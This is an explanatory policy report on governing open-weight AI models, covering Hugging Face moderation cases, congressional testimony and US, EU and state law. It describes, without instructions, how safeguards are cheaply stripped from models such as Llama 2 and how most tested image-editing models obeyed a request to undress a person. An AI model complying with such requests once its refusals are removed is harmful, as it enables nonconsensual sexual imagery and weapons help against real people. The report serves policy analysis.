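The defender's question about marginal risk was fair, because anyone with GPT-J and a collection of 4chan posts could have made something similar. But a company can reasonably refuse to distribute a model that people could get elsewhere. Delangue called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said the company would probably have tried to discourage it.

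In *Access to this model has been disabled*, Hugging Face objected to using the model to deliberately generate harmful content on websites that prohibit bots. That objection fits Kilcher's bots better than it fits the researchers who lost access along with everyone else.

The model remained available after the decision. The help page *GPT-4chan* for text-generation-webui, a popular program for running language models, directed users to download the model elsewhere. The decision also did not set a general rule against such models, since Hugging Face later hosted v2ray's *GPT4chan-8B*, another model trained on 4chan posts.

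Enforcement can also depend on who complains. In the case of the singing Xi Jinping model, 404 Media reported that Hugging Face removed models of Xi but not of Joe Biden. Hugging Face attributed the removal request to a rights holder.

### Models that no longer refuse

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The real number was probably higher, because Lin and colleagues had already found far more in 2025.

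Whether the policy against hacking tools applies to a model depends on what the model is designed for. A model that answers every question could help a criminal write malware, but could also help a novelist or a security researcher. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine".

In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same user's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that people could download after accepting conditions. In November the site still hosted models from other users that were advertised for attacks, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face has a rule against such advertising. When Stokel-Walker asked, the company did not explain why it had treated the models differently.

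Removing only the models with incriminating names would achieve little, because uploaders could rename them. Removing all uncensored models would be more effective but would also affect many legal uses. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he saw a difference between that and offering the result to everyone.

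### Sexual deepfakes

Hugging Face has more control over "Spaces", apps that let people use a model in a web browser. Users don't need to download the weights, so the app's owner or Hugging Face can filter requests and results much as the operator of a closed model can.

AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a test of the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces. The researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain instruction to undress them. Seven of the models complied. Only 3% of the Spaces the group audited showed any sign of checking the images they produced.

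The group also monitored what people asked for, partly by creating its own Spaces. It classed 73% of requests as sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all monitored requests) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The group found that 95% targeted women and 6.7% targeted a minor.

These percentages may not hold for the whole site, because the researchers concentrated on popular image editors. In their full report, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) also noted that they relied partly on a language model to judge the material. The direct test is harder to dismiss, because a single ordinary instruction was enough.

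Two days after the findings appeared, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter questioning what, "if anything", Hugging Face was doing to protect women and children. Loupia (2026) reported in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, had referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities.

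On 5 August, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tested Spaces and found some that could make such images. Hugging Face could use a similar program to look for violations without waiting for a victim to report them.

Downloadable models are harder to control. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users who wanted to preserve these models began uploading them to Hugging Face, which hosted more than 5,000, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

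The uploaders gave the files generic names such as "Test model" and kept a separate index showing whom each one imitated. A woman who searched Hugging Face for her name would not have found the model that imitated her, so she could not have reported it.

Hugging Face's policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people, and some have legitimate uses, such as satire, for which 404 Media pointed out somebody might use a model of Vladimir Putin. But most of the models were of female celebrities, and Civitai's users had often made nonconsensual pornography with such models. For *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer asked the company about celebrity models that were still on the site. Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and encouraged people to report it.

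It could have searched for many of them itself. The Zurich researchers had a digital fingerprint for each deleted Civitai model, and an unaltered copy has the same fingerprint wherever someone uploads it. Changing a file even slightly would defeat the check, but the uploaders would have to alter thousands of files.

The models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face amounted to roughly a tenth of those Civitai had deleted. Others may have been on different sites or private computers, so nobody can say how many disappeared. Civitai's ban still made the models harder to find for people who didn't know about the index.

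## What did legislators hear in testimony?

In 2023 members of the US Congress mostly asked witnesses whether open models were dangerous. By 2026 they were more likely to ask how American open models could compete with Chinese ones. The testimony depended a lot on whom the committees invited.

| Hearing in 2023 | Published, hosted or funded open models | Mainly sold closed models | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
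| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 16 May | None | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) |
| House Science, 22 June | Clément Delangue (Hugging Face), Shahin Farshchi (Lux Capital) | None | Jason Matheny (RAND), Rumman Chowdhury (Harvard), Dewey Murdick (Georgetown) |
| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 25 July | None | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
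| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, 12 September | None | Brad Smith (Microsoft) | William Dally (Nvidia), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) |
| Senate Intelligence, 19 September | Yann LeCun (Meta) | None | Jeffrey Ding (George Washington University), Benjamin Jensen (Marine Corps University) |

None of these panels included both a leading publisher of open weights and a leading seller of closed models, so the two never had to answer each other in public.

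In May, Altman asked senators to require licences for the most capable models. He said he didn't want to slow down open-source projects, but thought they should follow some rules because even a small model can do great harm.

### Delangue's case for openness

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology met 16 days after Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta. Nobody mentions LLaMA in the transcript.

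Delangue argued that openness served both safety and the national interest. He said the United States led in AI because its researchers had published their work. His main example was "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT. He also said open models let small firms share in the economic gains, and mentioned marble cutters who used AI to identify materials. On safety, he argued that openness let academics, non-profits and policymakers check the power of large companies.

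Delangue's written statement was more cautious. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he acknowledged that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors", but added that closed systems can hide illegal or harmful data from auditors. He thought people could misuse any system, open or closed, and that all needed safeguards.

Some of his evidence was weaker than he suggested. He gave watermarking as an example of safety work that researchers could do only with open models, but watermarking research didn't strictly need published weights. He also cited BLOOM's Stanford score, which mostly measured disclosure.

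Delangue asked Congress for:

- more money for the standards institute NIST, including for guidance on the risks of language models in particular
- a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers access to computing power and data
- detailed documentation of models, datasets and the process of making them

These requests would help honest developers and outside researchers. Neither his speech nor his written statement explained what a developer could do about a dangerous model once its weights had spread, which was the senators' main objection to LLaMA.

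The hearing also touched on copyright. Delangue compared Hugging Face to a library and suggested that society accept the use of copyrighted work for open science but treat private commercial use differently. He added that nobody can tell which works a closed system has used. That point is a good argument for publishing training data, but most developers who publish weights also keep their data private.

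### Should Congress regulate models or their uses?

The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked two witnesses about regulating particular uses of AI. Delangue favoured this approach and compared AI to software, which governments regulate when it is used in cars or banks but not in general. Matheny, asked a similar question, said that with the largest models, "we may not know enough in advance to specify the use cases".

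Delangue's approach works well for hospitals and banks, which regulators can inspect and fine, but it does little about anonymous scammers, who are already breaking the law. Matheny proposed acting earlier, while the developer still has the only copy. When Representative Brian Babin asked how to balance open research with national security, Matheny recommended mandatory testing of the largest models before anyone publishes them, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back".

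Delangue answered that secrecy had slowed the United States more than China. His answer didn't really address Matheny's proposal, because a developer can test a model and then publish it.

Matheny also wanted companies to report very large training runs, for example those using more than 10^26 calculations. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so LLaMA-65B, with 65.2 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, needed about 5.5 × 10^23. Matheny's example threshold was about 180 times higher and would have exempted LLaMA and nearly every model on Hugging Face at the time.

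Matheny suggested enforcing safety testing through the government's contracts with cloud companies. Any cloud company that wanted federal business would have to require safety tests from all its customers, including those with no federal contract. He compared this to the Common Rule, which protects human research subjects. The idea suits open models because developers who rent computers depend on a supplier during training, even if nobody can control the model later. But it would not reach developers who own their computers or rent them abroad.

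### Would rivals simply copy open models?

Ted Lieu, a Democrat with a computer science degree, said he generally supported open source but asked how America could stay ahead if "our peer competitors simply copy it". He said inventors come to the United States partly because its laws protect their inventions, and he didn't see how companies would make money from models they gave away.

Delangue replied that America led because of open science, and that its lead had shrunk as companies became more secretive. Lieu, whose question was about finished products, said he had no objection to open research. Delangue's best example was the transformer research paper, but a rival who reads it still has to pay for training, an expense that downloading a model's weights avoids.

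Murdick was less worried about China, which he called a peer innovator, "never far ahead and never far behind". He told members not to let fear of China deter them from overseeing AI. He wanted the government to collect reports of harm caused by AI and to learn how to request information about models and their training data.

Chowdhury asked for legal protection for outsiders who look for flaws in AI systems, since companies sometimes silence them by threatening to sue. When she worked at Twitter, the company invited the public to examine its photo-cropping program. People found that a single dot could change the crop, and that the program tended to cut out people in camouflage. Her team of PhDs hadn't thought of either problem. This supports Delangue's claim that outsiders find things insiders miss, but Chowdhury recommended access for independent auditors, which doesn't require publishing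 the weights.

Farshchi spoke mostly about competition. He said that the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train, and that Google and Microsoft were investing in startups on condition that the startups spend the money on the investor's computers. He wanted public computing resources to weaken the large companies' hold on the industry. He also praised MosaicML, a company that gave customers the whole model so that they could keep their data private.

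Farshchi's firm had invested in MosaicML and led Hugging Face's latest round of financing, so two of the five witnesses had a financial interest in Hugging Face. Lucas and Farshchi both disclosed the connection. Four days after the hearing, the data company Databricks announced it would buy MosaicML for $1.3 billion. Matheny and Murdick had no such stake, but their institutions had received grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

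### Three warnings to the Senate

Blumenthal brought up open models near the end of the hearing on 25 July 2023. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he called open source "an extraordinary resource" but said people had already abused it, for instance by adapting Stable Diffusion to make sexual images without consent. He then mentioned LLaMA and asked the witnesses for their views.

Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said he had supported open source throughout his career. He thought only a "tiny minority" of open code was dangerous, but that publishing that code would help people with little expertise or computing power do harm. He wanted the government to define which systems are dangerous, update the definition over time, and require careful evaluation before release. He also proposed that universities review AI projects as they review research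 in biology and medicine, because a wealthy criminal could use a university's code to train a dangerous model.

Amodei agreed, but with more qualifications. He considered small and medium-sized open models acceptable and said that the risks of those released so far were "relatively limited". He was worried about larger future models. Like Blumenthal and Hawley, he stressed that a developer loses control of a model after publishing it, saying "it's entirely out of your hands". He thought there might be ways to make safeguards on open models harder to remove, and told senators to challenge supporters of open release to find them. Researchers later made some progress, most notably by filtering dangerous material out of training data.

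Amodei also thought "open source" was a misleading name for what large companies were doing. The term usually refers to small developers improving a program quickly, whereas these companies were spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then giving up control of it. He thought they should have different obligations.

Russell wanted investigators to be able to trace harmful output to the model that produced it. He also suggested that developers might be liable for publishing something "ripe for misuse". If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets, he said, a label telling customers not to put more than a few ounces in one place would not excuse the company.

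Bengio also made a nuclear comparison, asking whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software, a question he credited to a colleague. Both comparisons assume that the product is extremely dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Millions of people also have harmless uses for a language model, whereas consumers have no ordinary use for enriched uranium. But Russell's narrower point about warnings is sound, because a licence that forbids terrorism does not show that a developer took reasonable care.

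Russell also wanted regulators to take systems off the market if they broke certain rules. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, liked the idea of recalls but said it had frustrated him that many consumers ignored them. Open models would make this problem much worse, because a fraudster has no reason to give up a copy.

The three witnesses broadly agreed, and the panel included no developer of open models who might have disagreed. Only Amodei sold a competing closed model, and Bengio warned against some uses of a practice that had helped his own career.

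Hawley opened the hearing by calling a world in which "one or two or three corporations" control AI "the true nightmare". The risk of such concentrated control is one of the main arguments for publishing weights.

### The licensing framework of September 2023

Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for legislation on 8 September. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose AI models", such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.

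The framework did not mention open models. As written, it would apparently require a licence for a GPT-4-class model whether or not the developer published the weights. The developer could test the model before publishing it, but afterwards would have trouble reporting incidents it couldn't see. The senators also didn't say whether someone who fine-tuned a licensed model would need another licence. Thousands of hobbyists might have to apply if they did, but otherwise someone could legally remove the safeguards required for the original licence.

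The proposed licensing framework, which Congress never enacted, could have increased the concentration of power that Hawley feared, because Microsoft could afford a licence more easily than a volunteer project could. A single rule for open and closed models still has some appeal, and Amodei proposed mandatory testing of both in 2026.

Smith, of Microsoft, supported the framework at the hearing on 12 September. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and could easily afford a licence. Dally, of Nvidia, doubted that the United States could contain the technology, because researchers had already published the main methods and many models, and anyone could send software around the world instantly. Nvidia sold chips to customers in many countries and stood to lose from tighter controls.

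### Closed forums and open hearings

The next day, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held the first of nine AI Insight Forums, which were closed to the public. Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Delangue attended. Hugging Face includes Delangue's opening statement in its list of policy documents.

According to The Washington Post, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology told the meeting that his team had spent $800 to strip the safeguards from Llama 2, which then explained how to make a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could find such instructions online. Harris had shown that the safeguards could be removed cheaply. Zuckerberg was right to raise the question of marginal risk, the risk the model adds to what is already available, but he did not prove that it was zero. RAND did not publish its comparison with internet access alone until the following January.

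The public hearings had no direct confrontation like this one, which voters could learn about only from people who talked to reporters. In an October 2023 opening statement, Chairman Frank Lucas criticised senators for making "an end run around the normal committee process" by meeting big technology companies in private (Lucas, 2023).

LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, presented the company's position in testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing lists Jensen and Ding as the other witnesses. LeCun argued that companies should develop AI in the open so that more people could examine and improve it and a handful of firms did not control it. He had an obvious interest, since Meta had released Llama 2 two months earlier.

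Ding argued that Americans overestimated China because they counted its scientific achievements and neglected how slowly new technologies spread through its economy, which he called a "diffusion deficit". If he was right, a country's strength in AI depends less on having the best model than on how many businesses use good ones. Open weights can help more businesses do so because companies can adapt them cheaply. They can help Chinese companies too, although those companies still need skilled staff and modern systems to use them.

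### An inquiry in Britain

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee examined the same dispute in 2023 and published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, in February 2024. The committee heard from companies on both sides, including Meta, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Google. It declined to favour either open or closed models. It recommended that the government make competition an explicit aim of AI policy, review the security implications of open models quickly, and avoid rules that would stifle low-risk open models. It also warned that large companies might influence regulation in their own favour.

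The Lords' approach was closer to Amodei's distinction between smaller and larger models than to a general defence or condemnation of openness. But they left the government the hard task of deciding which open models were low-risk.

### From misuse to China

On 17 September 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at AI companies. The hearing was mainly about companies' internal safety practices and whistleblower protection, but two of the witnesses had taken opposite positions on open models. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, had published an article calling open-source AI "uniquely dangerous", and Margaret Mitchell worked for Hugging Face.

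Attention moved to China after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. At a House Science subcommittee hearing that April, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University called for an "open research environment" with public datasets and a permanent National AI Research Resource, according to MeriTalk. Delangue, Farshchi and Amodei had all supported the resource in 2023, though they disagreed about publishing weights. Nearly two years later, witnesses were still asking Congress to put the resource into law.

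OpenAI had also changed its position. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate to require licences, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring developers to vet systems before release would be "disastrous", according to a summary quoted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He also said that OpenAI would soon publish an open model, which it did that August.

By 2026 much of the testimony was about distillation. On 16 April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House select committee on China that Chinese developers create fraudulent accounts, send American models huge numbers of questions and train on the answers. Mahmood noted that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of this. Those three companies are well placed to detect suspicious accounts, but they also compete with the companies they accuse.

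That month the select committee and the House Homeland Security Committee began a joint investigation into Chinese models. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor. They also held closed-door discussions with federal agencies, companies and academics. In their November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the committees compared Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

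The comparison is useful for a company that can't easily switch models, but it leaves out that a business with a downloaded model can keep running it without the developer's permission. The report warned that newer Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so future versions may cost more or be harder to get.

The committees found that American companies chose Chinese models for their low cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and that the United States lacked a competitive alternative. They titled their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative". Congress was already considering a bill with a similar aim. In June, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute cited a draft of the Open-Source AI Leadership Act in testimony to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee (Chilson, 2026). He had also argued for open models in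 a government consultation two years before. The full committee planned to examine the bill on 1 September, according to Legis1.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September 2026 that Chinese firms distil American closed models and that developing more open-source AI at home was key to pushing back (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He also called distillation a polite scientific word for theft, according to 观察者网's *美财长放话：这是反制中国的一种方式* (2026), a Chinese account based on South China Morning Post reporting. A Chinese embassy spokesperson replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique.

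Bessent's argument for more American open models is stronger on keeping users than on protecting technology. Such models might win customers from Chinese ones, but they wouldn't stop distillation, because a Chinese company could download an open model and copy its abilities even more easily than it can copy those of a closed one.

Representative Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it may not matter whether the good guys or the bad guys build it. Bessent insisted that it mattered a great deal. A preference for American models doesn't answer Lynch's objection, because a developer in either country would give up control of its model by publishing the weights.

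In 2023 Delangue presented community moderation to Congress as part of a safer path for AI. In a July 2026 letter about sexual deepfakes, the Joint Economic Committee asked him how it worked. The letter asked who was responsible for preventing misuse of an app on Hugging Face: the company, the app's operator, the model's developer or another supplier. It also asked how victims could notify the company, and requested answers by 20 August.

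### Did the witnesses' forecasts come true?

Amodei made the most specific forecast in July 2023. He said Anthropic had spent six months studying biological risks with outside experts and found that AI could fill in some steps of making a weapon, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that within two to three years it could fill in all the missing steps, which would let many more people carry out large-scale attacks. At the end of the hearing, he told senators to aim to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026 and said they might need them in 2024.

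The date has passed without public proof that AI can do this. In the 2025 trials, language models helped novices a lot with biology problems on a computer but little, if at all, in the laboratory. Anthropic added stricter protections to a new Claude model in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make such a weapon, though it had not established that the model would. On 27 July 2026, three years and two days after his testimony, Amodei was still writing about what sufficiently capable models might do.

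His forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. He predicted a substantial risk, not an attack, and the 2025 trials didn't test the stronger models of 2026. He was also talking about the most advanced models, which were closed, so open ones would presumably reach the same level somewhat later. Still, senators who heard "two to three years" might reasonably have expected clearer evidence by now.

Matheny's warning about hacking has held up better than Amodei's forecast. In June 2023 he told the House that language models might one day produce capable cyber weapons cheaply and at scale. By September 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 could write working exploits, and an attacker had used AI agents against South Korean banks. Matheny had set no date, however, which made his forecast easier to satisfy than Amodei's. He also said that AI could strengthen defences, and urged research to ensure that defenders gained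 more than attackers.

Murdick misjudged China's interest in language models. He told the House that deploying them did not appear to be a priority for China's leaders, because a chatbot might say something politically embarrassing. According to the House committees' 2026 report, China's State Council has since issued a directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Murdick was more accurate when he described China as never far behind.

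Neither Lieu nor Delangue clearly won their exchange. By 2026 American companies had the strongest closed models, but most of the capable open models were Chinese. Delangue could argue that the United States had lost ground where it stopped publishing, and Lieu could reply that it had kept its lead where it protected its products. By then, however, American officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying the protected products too.

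## What rules apply to publishing weights?

As of December 2026, Congress had passed no law specifically about publishing model weights. Federal policy moved from studying restrictions in 2023 to promoting open models in 2025. The European Union's AI Act exempts all but the most powerful open-source models from some duties. California, New York and Illinois regulate only developers of very large models, and none forbids them to publish weights.

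### From studying restrictions to promoting openness

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the figure Matheny had suggested to the House in June, but it did not restrict open weights. In a separate clause, the White House (2023) wrote that publishing weights could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy.

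The department gave the job to its National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which received 332 comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) compared three policies: restricting publication, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness.

NTIA thought restrictions might stop criminals and hostile governments from building on American models. But restrictions would slow safety research and could drive talent and investment abroad. They would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software. A hands-off policy would burden developers least, but the government would learn less about new dangers and have fewer ways to respond.

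The agency chose monitoring mainly because it had too little evidence of marginal risk, and it did not conclude that open models were safe. It wrote that the evidence could not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

Under NTIA's plan, the government would pick indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses. If a model crossed a threshold, officials would consider acting, though not necessarily by restricting the weights. They might control the physical materials for a weapon, for example, or improve email filters against phishing. NTIA also wanted the government to audit the best closed models, because open models will probably have similar abilities later. NTIA called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway".

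In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months. NTIA's own study had taken nine months from the executive order to publication, so a government that starts its study only after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model will probably be too late. NTIA's plan could work only if officials had set the thresholds and responses in advance, and the agency admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

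NTIA also doubted that size was a good way to identify dangerous models. Biden's order had defined the models of concern partly as those with at least tens of billions of weights. But Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion, beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on several benchmarks, and the image generators that people used to make child abuse material had fewer than 10 billion weights.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called for "leading open models founded on American values" and argued that such models had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers worldwide might adopt them as standards, as FedScoop (2025) reported. The plan left the decision to publish with the developer. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected because some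 in the administration worried that China was benefiting from what Americans shared.

The plan also gave NTIA the new task of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. It did not refute the agency's earlier warnings about future risks, and it was not binding on developers.

### Does the 2026 testing framework cover open models?

The White House's *Executive Order 14409*, signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The National Security Agency's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not distinguish open models from closed ones, and it rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for publishing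 or distributing a model.

Officials presented the framework to companies on 4 August but did not plan to publish it, so public accounts rely on people who attended or were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) also reported that the framework seemed to exclude open models, and that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

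Axios reported that the framework excludes all open models. Other accounts are narrower but compatible with this. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described an exemption for open models made by US companies, and 观察者网 relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese ones would not need testing either. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which drew on American press reports, noted that open models might face review later if their capabilities jumped.

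The exemption seems backwards if testing is meant to catch dangers before they become irreversible, since a developer can withdraw a closed model but not one whose weights are public. The definition also leaves a gap, because every model's weights are private before release, and a company could perhaps avoid review by announcing that it intended to publish them.

The exemption has a practical defence, however. Chinese developers probably wouldn't give unreleased models to an American security agency, so a review might delay only the American open models that the administration wants to promote. Tests of closed models can also warn officials about abilities that open models will soon have, as NTIA suggested. But these tests don't show whether a particular open model's safeguards will survive fine-tuning.

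The exemption did not reassure everyone it was meant to help. Smaller and open-source laboratories told Fortune that such safety frameworks could entrench closed models. Officials had briefed only a handful of companies, and no one else knew who would become a trusted partner with early access to the strongest systems.

Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposed granting that protection on the condition that the laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. These evaluations would supply the testing that the federal framework lacks for open models, although a fixed schedule could put evaluators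 under pressure to pass a doubtful model.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video from text and its training used more than 10^23 operations. LLaMA-65B, trained with about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, would have qualified, but LLaMA-7B, trained with about 4 × 10^22, would not.

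The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Open-source models are exempt from some of them unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
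| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |

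To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights along with information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The developer also may not charge for the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Meta's Llama licences probably fail these conditions because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

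The two duties that remain for exempt models are well chosen, because weights reveal little about a model's training data and open developers seldom publish full details of it. A summary gives much less detail, but it can help a writer or programmer decide whether to complain.

A developer can ask the Commission to accept that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. This flexibility is useful because computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. GLM-5.3, for example, became much better at hacking without a new base model.

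The Commission has also published a code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The code's security commitments require a company to protect the weights of a systemic-risk model until it publishes or securely deletes them. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025), but companies that don't sign must still comply with the law.

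### What did the 2026 amendments change?

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU AI Act in July, mostly to delay rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. It did not change developers' duties for general-purpose models, the open-source exemption or the 10^25 threshold. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) confirms that the amendments did not suspend or defer those duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

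The amendments also added bans that affect open image generators. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from 2 December 2026 nobody may offer an AI system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover systems with other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them.

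Legislators recognised that open developers have fewer ways to respond to misuse. When people get around a system's safeguards, the developer's corrective measures need only be reasonable given its method of release, "such as open-source releases". But the developer must still take precautions beforehand. The regulation's examples include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, both of which a developer can do before publishing weights.

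It is hard to say how much tampering the developer must anticipate. The ban covers images that people can produce without "significant technical modification". Switching off a filter, as users could with Stable Diffusion, probably doesn't count as significant. Fine-tuning a model on one person's face is a harder case, because it changes the weights but many amateurs can do it.

### Why did open-source developers fight SB 1047?

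California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

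Early drafts could be read as requiring a developer to shut down copies on other people's computers, which is impossible once the weights are public. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that August that people would hesitate to build on a model if someone might delete it. By then the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, so her objection was largely out of date.

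Li also made a stronger objection, that the bill would hold the original developer liable for other people's misuse. Under the final text, a fine-tuned version remained the original developer's responsibility unless someone had spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations on changing it. Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that, so a developer would have had to consider what people could do with its model after removing them.

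For critics of open weights, this was the point of the bill. They could add that it required only reasonable care and covered no open model then available. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest Llama model, which is well below the 10^26 threshold. Open-source developers worried about later models, because nobody knew whether a court would consider it reasonable to publish weights when the developer knew how cheaply people could strip the safeguards. That uncertainty alone might have deterred a release.

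Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main complaint was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He did not base the veto on the case for open models.

### The state laws that passed

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning they do themselves. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments.

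SB 53 counts publishing weights as a release, because its definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. It doesn't require a shutdown switch or make the original developer liable for every altered version. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a published model has no duties under the law, which covers only people who themselves use enough computing power to meet the threshold.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. The developer of a closed model may discover an incident by monitoring its own service, but the developer of an open model will usually depend on victims, journalists or the police to learn of one.

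SB 53 also sets part of the baseline for marginal risk. A developer can disregard information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, but other foundation models don't count as sources. It therefore can't dismiss a danger merely because a rival's open model already provides the same instructions. Without this rule, each release could make the next one look harmless.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause could have blocked the publication of some weights, but the governor and legislature dropped it in negotiations.

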